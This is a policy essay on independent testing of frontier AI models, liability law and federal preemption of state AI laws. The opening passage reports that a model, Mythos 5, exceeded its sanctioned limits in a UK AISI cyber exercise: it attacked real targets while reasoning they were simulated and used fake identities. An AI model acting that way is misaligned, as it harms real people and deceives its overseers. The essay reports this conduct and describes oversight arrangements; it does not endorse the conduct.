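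On October 23 the institute and the company published separate investigations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the episode as partly a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably respect the limits it had been given. The technical report behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes rebuilding the original exercise as a simulation and running models through it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on weak grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

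Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations. The company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they differed on why newer models had done better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic may have trained the newer models better, or they may have noticed more often that they were being tested. The disagreement is reassuring in one respect, because a tester that could only repeat the company's interpretation would add nothing.

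Judging by these documents, Anthropic responded well to an embarrassing finding. It did not dispute the facts, and it described its own product more harshly than the institute did. But the finding did less harm to Anthropic than it might have. Mythos 5 was already in use when the test took place, so no launch depended on the result, and the institute could not impose a penalty.

Anthropic deserves less credit for what it did in between. On September 1, four weeks after the institute's first report, it released Mythos 5.1 without letting the British testers examine it beforehand. The *Financial Times* called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. According to TNW's summary of that report, comparable American organizations did receive access, and Anthropic gave no public explanation. The company did publish its own evidence that the new model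 was safer. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Outside testers are useful for checking this kind of claim, but the British institute had no opportunity to do so before the launch.

The timing does not prove that Anthropic was punishing the institute. British officials feared a broader protectionist turn among American companies, which the Trump administration wanted. Washington had restricted exports of Mythos 5 in June, and at first only selected American organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Politics is not a full explanation either, because the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 under similar limits. OpenAI, which fared much better in the August report, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

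Whatever the reason, the episode exposed a weakness in the signal. Customers could infer something from a missing test if they expected every major model to have one and noticed when one didn't. Here they learned that a test was missing because people familiar with the matter spoke to a newspaper. A company that can choose which models to submit, without having to disclose the ones it holds back, can gain credibility from its good results and avoid some of the bad ones.

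### Whether private evaluators can take the government's place

Six weeks after that launch, on October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from a different tester, METR, would have access to its offices and resources resembling an employee's. The team's six members can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). They have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

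These terms were a concession. Five days later, METR published a review under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during the company's review. But readers had to trust that Anthropic would have allowed a damning review to be published.

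The timing fits Lerner and Tirole's prediction that a weaker reputation calls for a stricter certifier. It also fits Suchman's account of how organizations recover from a scandal by admitting a limited failing and inviting in a watchdog as a kind of guarantee against repeating it. Outside pressure also played a part. Anthropic had recently signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A private evaluator satisfies that pledge, so officials as well as customers may accept one.

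METR has shown that it can criticize a company whose work it reviews. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim about the danger from automated AI research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

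The redaction rules matter more than the lack of a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had occurred and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Outsiders therefore know how much they are missing, but have to accept METR's judgment about what the missing evidence means.

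OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter a good deal around a launch, when a bad finding does the most damage.

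| Tester | Access | Publication | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models before release, often with safeguards off; some private details of safeguards | Publishes a selection of results | Not stated in its incident report |
| CAISI | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced; classified settings possible | Had stopped publishing research by November 2026 | Unknown, because the agreements are private |
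| METR at Anthropic | Resembles an employee's, including internal tools | No company veto | Non-public information; METR may disclose that this happened |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Embedded, within an agreed scope | Independent, but OpenAI may request delays | Confidential information |

METR is more open about its own terms than either government institute. It can also work with companies that have no agreement with the American center. In early 2026, Meta joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot that gave METR access to each company's most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

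METR's independence has limits. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A company can end such an arrangement, just as it can withhold a model from UK AISI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If she is right, the credibility of any tester's approval depends heavily on its reputation for good judgment, which testers outside government can also earn.

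Government testers have access to secrets, so defense officials will give less weight to a private evaluator's opinion on some questions about weapons and cyberattacks. But METR's closer access may produce the better assessment of a model's honesty or of the pace of research inside a company.

Private evaluators therefore reduce what a company would lose if a government institute closed. In the earlier example, each developer valued the center's survival at $20 million. If $12 million of that came from credibility, and private evaluators could supply $9 million of it, the center's survival would be worth only $11 million to each developer. Signing a joint letter would still be worthwhile, but a sustained campaign was already too expensive for one company and would be even harder to justify. Developers that sell to defense and intelligence agencies would lose the most if the center closed,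 since those customers care most about the tests that only a government can run.

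## Whether testing protects a company from lawsuits

No public evidence shows that a testing agreement protects a company from lawsuits. NIST's announcements include no such protection, and the unpublished memoranda are very unlikely to provide it. A non-binding agreement between a developer and an agency cannot take away an outsider's right to sue over an injury, which would require a statute or a court ruling.

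Later government schemes have been just as vague about legal rewards. After the executive order of June 2026, Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported that questions remained about what developers would get for volunteering their models. The administration reportedly declined to publish the final terms, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the White House accord Anthropic and five other companies signed in September created no new regulatory requirements, and that President Trump described it as morally binding. A moral commitment gives a company little help in defending itself against a lawsuit.

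Companies that take part in testing still get sued. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in 2026, although the company had been a partner of the American institute since 2024. The state brought claims under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case. It also named Sam Altman personally as a defendant.

### How a test could help a defendant

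Suppose a developer gives the American center a model three weeks before launch. The testers find a jailbreak that makes the model write working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The developer blocks that jailbreak and releases the model. Four months later a criminal uses a variant of that jailbreak to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for $40 million.

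To win a negligence claim, the hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the damage. The developer would present the test as evidence of care, since it had invited outside experts to attack its model and had fixed what they found. A jury might be impressed, but it could still decide that a careful company would have looked for variants. American courts ordinarily treat even compliance with a binding safety rule as evidence of care rather than conclusive proof, so a voluntary test should count for less.

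It may count for more than usual in AI cases, though, because juries have little else to go on. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who is responsible for harm by AI agents or how careful developers have to be. The hospital's case might even fail at the first step, if the court held that the developer had no duty to protect strangers from a criminal.

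A compliance defense would protect the developer better. Such a defense is a statutory rule that lets a defendant defeat a claim by proving that it met a stated standard. In a weaker version, the court presumes that the company took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. If Congress had created such a defense for developers that complete the center's evaluation and carry out its recommendations, the two sides would argue mainly about whether the developer had complied. If the testers had recommended blocking the whole family of jailbreaks and the developer had blocked only one, it would lose the defense.

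A safe harbor goes further by barring certain claims against any company that meets a condition, such as holding a certificate for the model. The judge could dismiss the hospital's case before its lawyers had seen the developer's files, even if the fix had been poor. Most proposals make an exception for serious misconduct, so the hospital might still get to trial by alleging that the developer had knowingly ignored the danger.

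The legal protection a government review can justify depends on what the reviewer decided. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a medical device case, the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that regulators had cleared because it resembled an older product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it barred most state-law claims over a catheter that regulators had approved after reviewing its safety and effectiveness. Medtronic relied in both cases on a statute that displaced some state requirements, and AI developers have no such statute.

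Neither AI institute approves anything. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would keep it that way even after testing became compulsory. The center would recommend fixes, and developers would "remain responsible for deployment decisions". Companies would still choose their launch dates, but they would lose the best argument for immunity, which is that the government has already judged the product safe enough to sell.

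### How a test could hurt a defendant

A test can also prove that a company knew of a danger before release. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. In his account, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

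B < P × L

Suppose a broader filter would have stopped the attack on the hospital and would have cost the developer $2 million, including a short launch delay. Before the test, the developer put the chance of such an attack at 1 percent, so the expected loss was $400,000 and skipping the filter was reasonable. After the testers broke the model, a sensible estimate was 10 percent, which raised the expected loss to $4 million and made skipping the filter careless. The model was equally dangerous before and after the test, but the developer is easier to sue afterward because it can no longer claim ignorance.

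Avoiding tests does not reliably protect a company from lawsuits, because courts also ask what a reasonable company would have found out. If every major rival sends its models to testers, a plaintiff can argue that the one company that refused was careless. The Institute for Law & AI has recommended that Congress create an explicit duty to test for emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear in a model without anyone having planned them. Under such a duty, failing to test could itself be a breach of it.

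Plaintiffs already build cases on what companies knew. Explore New Jersey's *Former New Jersey Attorney General Matt Platkin Takes OpenAI to Court* describes one such case, brought by a lawyer who later filed a much larger suit against five AI companies. Under this theory, a company that knows its system can behave dangerously in foreseeable use may be liable for negligent design, for failing to warn users and for deceptive claims about safety. A government report would strongly support that argument because it is dated and comes from people with no stake in the case.

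A developer can reduce the risk by fixing what the testers find and disclosing it. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, disclosed a serious jailbreak that the company was still fixing. The disclosure would help OpenAI answer a claim that it had hidden the problem, but a plaintiff could also ask why it launched the model before finishing the repair. American federal courts do not accept repairs made after an injury as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them, but that rule does not cover warnings a company received before the injury.

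### Who could obtain the records

The hospital would probably get the test results from the developer. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The hospital could demand the developer's copy of the report, its engineers' messages about the report and the record of what they changed. If the documents contained trade secrets, the judge would normally restrict who could read them instead of letting the developer withhold them. Attorney-client privilege would probably not help the developer either, because government testers do not give legal advice.

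Getting the same papers from the government would be harder. An agency that is not a party to a lawsuit can more easily resist handing them over, and some of the tests may be classified. Classification can also hurt a developer, because it may be unable to show a jury that its model passed.

Journalists and campaigners are the least able to obtain test reports. The Freedom of Information Act, the American public-records law, exempts classified material and confidential commercial information, and NIST withheld the testing memoranda on similar commercial grounds. British law has comparable exemptions for national security and commercial interests. A report could therefore stay secret from the public for years and still appear in a lawsuit.

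The number of records is likely to grow. Fortune (2026) reports that the unpublished federal framework includes a 30-day review in high-security environments with detailed access logs. These logs could show how long a company had to deal with a finding before launch. OpenAI's blueprint would have developers publish the center's findings and their own responses, so plaintiffs would not have to demand them.

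The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Obernolte introduced in July, proposes another approach. Licensed private organizations would assess the largest developers, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive certain reports and referrals. Florida's suit shows why a company might not want attorneys general to receive them. The bill would protect trade secrets and let developers redact some material, but it would still create an official record of whether a company's precautions were adequate. It defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a comparison similar to the one a jury makes in a negligence case.

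### Bills that offered relief

California's SB 813, from 2025, was an early attempt to offer AI developers legal protection in exchange for outside review. It would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the state Senate's appropriations committee that year. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* similarly proposed that developers who accept private certification should be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Neither plan relied on a government institute to run the tests, so SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to defend the private certifiers but no reason to defend CAISI.

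An Illinois bill would have given developers much more protection from lawsuits while requiring less of them. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land. Its central provision would have protected a developer that "did not intentionally or recklessly cause the critical harms," as quoted in The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*. The developer also had to publish safety and transparency reports. According to Quartz (2026), critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI supported the bill.

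Oddly, its thresholds would still have let the hospital in the example sue over its $40 million loss, but would have required the victims of a disaster 25 times as large to prove recklessness. A developer could have met the publication condition without giving any outsider access to its model. Government testing might even have weakened the shield, because a report identifying a specific danger would have helped victims show that the company was reckless to go ahead.

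Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and would set up a system for reporting catastrophic risks. It would also make a developer liable if its model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. SB 3444 was still in committee in April, when experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass, partly because Illinois had taken a leading role in regulating AI.

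By June 2 OpenAI had changed its emphasis. Its blueprint recommended three state measures as the basis for federal law, and the Illinois one was SB 315, not SB 3444, which the company had supported in the spring. The company wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". The word "blanket" would still allow narrower protection, and OpenAI could argue that SB 3444 was never a blanket safe harbor because it had an exception for recklessness. Still, OpenAI would have had little reason to write that sentence if it were counting on Congress for immunity.

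Other federal proposals differ on whether to shield developers from lawsuits. One set of recommendations that The Fulcrum summarizes would free developers from responsibility when third parties misuse their tools, though the summary does not link this protection to testing. Ball has also written a draft statute that would displace state rules on how developers design, train and release models, but it would preserve the states' common law and consumer protection law, so the hospital could still sue. A company may therefore gain relief from state AI regulations without gaining protection from lawsuits.

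### Moves to make suits easier

By the autumn of 2026, most of the activity in Washington aimed to hold developers liable. The Trump administration favored lawsuits over regulation. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks thought existing liability law would work better than new rules. Granting developers immunity for taking a voluntary test would undermine the administration's policy of using the threat of lawsuits to keep them careful.

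Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A Senate draft from September would create a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An earlier draft, the Trump America AI Act, also proposed a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg law firm alert, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

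On October 7 Lori Trahan released the draft of her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the bill is meant to clarify when developers are liable for harm that their agents cause. The hospital is one of these third parties because it never bought the model or agreed to the developer's terms. Trahan is also Obernolte's partner on the preemption draft, but developers that welcomed her help there could not assume that she would help protect them from lawsuits. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, also on October 7.

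Some of these efforts would make it less relevant how careful a company was. Product liability law focuses on whether a product was defective or lacked proper warnings. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot maker to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties and attorneys general sue, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect. A clean test report would then be no defense, although testing could still save a developer money by preventing the disaster.

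On November 12 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their evidence included documented cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology might destroy humanity. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices. According to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the challenged practices include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. The legal theory is ambitious, and no court had ruled on any of these claims when the suit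 was filed.

The plaintiffs treated the American center's testing partners the same as Meta, which the center had not announced as a partner. Evidence of careful testing may help the companies argue that their conduct is reasonable, but it does not rebut a claim that nobody should be building these systems. A statute that specifically permitted building them might protect the companies, because California's Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that a legislature has specifically permitted. A voluntary memorandum does not give a developer that permission.

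### Whether relief would be a good bargain

Supporters of liability relief argue that the law now penalizes companies for looking for problems. A developer that invites testers in may end up with a damaging report in its files that it might otherwise have avoided. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls immunity a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. In principle, a company that fears lawsuits less can be more open about its practices. Relief would also give reluctant companies a reason to join, at no direct cost to taxpayers.

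The victims would bear the cost instead, and the developer would have less reason to prevent the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to find risks, test for them and build protections before release. In the hospital example, the developer should spend $2 million on a broader filter because it might otherwise have to pay $40 million. With full immunity, it would save nothing by spending more than its certificate required. Preventing harm would then depend on how good the test was, and UK AISI itself thought in 2024 that the science was too immature for certification.

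This objection is hard to answer if the relief is a broad safe harbor, especially one that a company can enter by publishing documents. It is weaker against a limited presumption of care. Congress could confine the presumption to the dangers that the testers examined and withdraw it from any developer that hid information or ignored a recommended fix. A company would then benefit from taking part, and an injured hospital would still have a case if the company had been careless.

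So far, companies can only hope that testing will protect them from lawsuits. Testing gives a developer some useful evidence that it took care, but its lawyers could reasonably warn that the same test may produce the best evidence against it. Relief from liability also became less likely in November, when Democrats who want to regulate AI won back Congress. For now, the prospect of legal protection gives companies little additional reason to want the center to survive, and it can't explain much of their support for testing.

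The hope of legal protection could still affect what developers lobby for. As with relief from state laws, it would give them a reason to fight for the center's budget only if the protection required a new evaluation of every major model. A shield like the one in Illinois, which required only published reports, would give them no such reason. A developer that worries about lawsuits also has reason to prefer a tester that reports privately and writes little down, even if it wants the center to survive. Its lawyers may therefore not mind that the American center has stopped publishing its research.

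## How companies tied testing to relief from state laws

Developers had more reason to hope for relief from state AI laws than for immunity from lawsuits. In 2025 OpenAI publicly asked for that relief in return for taking part in federal testing. Politicians have since made several attempts to override state laws, most of which would have given companies relief whether or not anyone tested their models.

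### How federal preemption works

Under the supremacy clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt state law expressly, by writing that no state may regulate a certain matter. Suppose California requires developers to publish safety plans, and Congress then reserves the regulation of safety plans to the federal government. A developer could ask a court to block enforcement of California's law, even though the law had not been repealed. Congress can instead set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones. Developers that complain of a "patchwork" of state rules usually want Congress to prohibit stricter state requirements.

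Preempting state AI laws takes an act of Congress, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) explains. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. An agency's regulations can displace state law only within powers Congress has given the agency, and NIST has no such power over AI models. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The American center therefore cannot offer developers relief from state law in a testing agreement.

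### SB 1047 and the first testing agreements

The first American testing agreements coincided with the final votes on a California bill, SB 1047. The state Assembly passed it on August 28, 2024. The state Senate gave final approval the next day, when NIST announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

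OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor on August 21 that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Anthropic had asked for amendments in July and obtained many of them. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, even when they were used for low-risk tasks. In his veto message, he also mentioned the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks, but he rejected the idea that California had no role.

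The dates are consistent with the suspicion that companies signed up for federal testing to weaken the case for a state law, but they do not prove it. On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman wrote that testing should happen "at a national level", which shows that OpenAI had a use for federal testing in its argument against state law. He had said about four weeks earlier that OpenAI was working on an agreement with the institute, so the company did not improvise one in response to the final votes. The bill could still have influenced the talks, because it had already passed the state Senate once when he said this. Anthropic's conduct is harder to reconcile with the suspicion, because it signed on the same terms while leaning toward the bill.

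### OpenAI's proposal of March 2025

On March 13, 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), signing as the company's vice president of global affairs, proposed a partnership in which companies would give the government information and access to models. In exchange, they would get relief from the 781 AI bills he counted in state legislatures that year.

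Companies would have dealt with the federal government through a single "front door". The Commerce Department would have run it with the White House's AI adviser, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Participation would have been "purely voluntary and optional" for both start-ups and large companies. The government would have offered testing at secure federal sites, compared American models with foreign ones and coordinated standards for national security risks.

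In return, the government would have shared tools and classified intelligence about threats, including spying by foreign states, with participating companies. It would also have made federal contracts easier for them to get and strongly protected any information they handed over. The companies would also have received "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier model security. Lehane named one example, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier. No state then had a comparable law in force, so OpenAI was seeking protection mainly from laws that legislators might pass later.

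According to a footnote, preemption would require an act of Congress. In an interview that day, Lehane said that "part of the incentive" for working with the institute should be that companies "don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be far worse than federal oversight (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules*, 2025).

OpenAI's proposal offered relief only to "participating companies", so a developer that stayed away would have remained subject to state law. This could have made the institute very valuable to the companies that took part. But the proposal set no standard for models to meet, so a company could apparently have obtained relief by submitting a model with weak safeguards and then releasing it unchanged. OpenAI also did not explain what would happen to the relief if the institute closed.

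### Attempts to override the states without testing

Congress took up preemption within months, but did not tie it to testing. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money, because the special procedure for budget bills excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, blames its failure on this workaround and on vague drafting. According to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a deal with Cruz and then led the effort to remove the moratorium.

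The Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed. Supporters tried again late in the year through the annual defense bill, but failed. By then the case for a moratorium was largely economic. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion (S&P Global, 2025). The US Chamber of Commerce also backed a moratorium.

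President Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and used federal broadband grants to pressure the states. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time and that the plaintiff has to prove each law unconstitutional. In Colorado, the Justice Department relied on a suit by xAI, which later became one of the center's testing partners. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were regulating AI more six months after the order.

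In March 2026 the White House returned to Congress with a legislative framework and asked for a law by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their powers to protect children and consumers, but they would lose control over the development of models. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the White House calling that development "an inherently interstate phenomenon."

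### The House draft of June 2026

Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 4, 2026, put preemption and oversight back into one bill. It would have established the American center in law and authorized it to evaluate AI systems and pay technical experts more than ordinary federal salaries. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times the center's budget, and the power to charge large developers and auditors fees. The center would have left NIST and become something close to a regulator.

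Private auditors would have done most of the compulsory checking. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor licensed by the center. The auditor would have judged whether the framework was adequate and whether the company followed it, then reported to the center. Violations could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The draft gave auditors, but not developers, immunity from claims over losses caused by the audited models.

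In exchange, states would have been unable for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office expected this to displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with a California law on disclosing training data. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and injured people could still have sued under common law.

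There was disagreement over how much other state law the draft would have preempted. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that judges would probably consider a state law's practical effect, whatever its wording. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the court found that the ban in effect regulated them. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be preempted if a developer could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed, but would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

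The sponsors did narrow it, and they introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 after seven weeks of comments. In *What They’re Saying*, a collection of reactions from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called the act by far the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction. The collection includes praise from policy groups and researchers but none from a frontier developer. TechNet, an association of technology executives, said in a separate statement on the bill that America needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks.

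Developers could still spend months under neither state nor federal rules if preemption took effect before the federal rules did. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, wanted the bill to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, officials have 180 days to write the main regulations, and large developers have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

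The new bill would also move the licensing of auditors from the center to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, so developers would depend less on the center. The bill, which was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, gave companies a reason to care about federal oversight but little reason to care about the center.

### Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a different approach on October 7. Under her framework, NIST would write enforceable standards for dangerous models, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Government and outside experts would also test models continuously. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles,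 which do not include preemption of state laws.

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports a committee aide's suggestion that government experts could test whether AI systems help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers could examine whether AI agents deceive their operators. The framework had no legislative text yet, and Cantwell's staff had not settled the penalties. She had earlier co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, to write the American center into law with a voluntary role.

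Cantwell's framework combines the most demanding oversight of developers with the least relief from state laws. It may still become part of a deal, because Cruz, who chaired the committee, wanted any federal standard to address the "patchwork" of state laws, and Cantwell's influence grew when Democrats won back Congress in November. Companies that want preemption may now have to accept a stricter testing law to get it.

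### What the companies wanted and what they spent

OpenAI has changed its position considerably. In March 2025 it wanted protection from state bills in return for voluntary testing. By June 2026 it was proposing that Congress copy the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, require developers to submit models to the center before release, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. It calls this "reverse federalism". Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, adds that until Congress acts, states can build a de facto national standard by passing matching laws. He also described the work on the Obernolte and Trahan draft as a productive step.

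Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium. In June of that year, Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that ten years was far too long and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. A year later the company proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation that would let the government block or reverse a release, which goes well beyond anything OpenAI has accepted.

Other developers have mostly favored preemption. Google asked the White House in March 2025 to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. The *Financial Times* reported that June that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. xAI's record is mixed. Its founder, Elon Musk, publicly supported SB 1047, but the company later sued over Colorado's law.

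Much of the political money has gone through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants a single national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta had set aside $65 million for state races by February 2026, according to the *New York Times*. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes preempting state laws unless Congress passes strong safeguards.

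These sums are large compared with the center's $10 million budget, which Leading the Future's initial commitments alone would have covered for ten years. The companies and their allies evidently thought relief from state laws was worth a costly campaign, so it could plausibly motivate them to support a testing body if the two were firmly linked. But the money bought influence over elections and AI policy generally, so it doesn't show how much anyone would spend to protect the center.

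### The case for one federal standard

Companies have a good argument that the federal government should run the tests, because it has classified intelligence and weapons experts that no state can match. Lehane adds that developers need consistent standards and timelines, and that conflicting rules would take money from safety work, especially at small companies. Bullock, who is outside the industry, partly agrees. He doubts that Illinois can run a complicated audit program for companies in other states, and points out that xAI satisfies California's law with a cursory safety framework. Federal officials could set a minimum quality for such documents.

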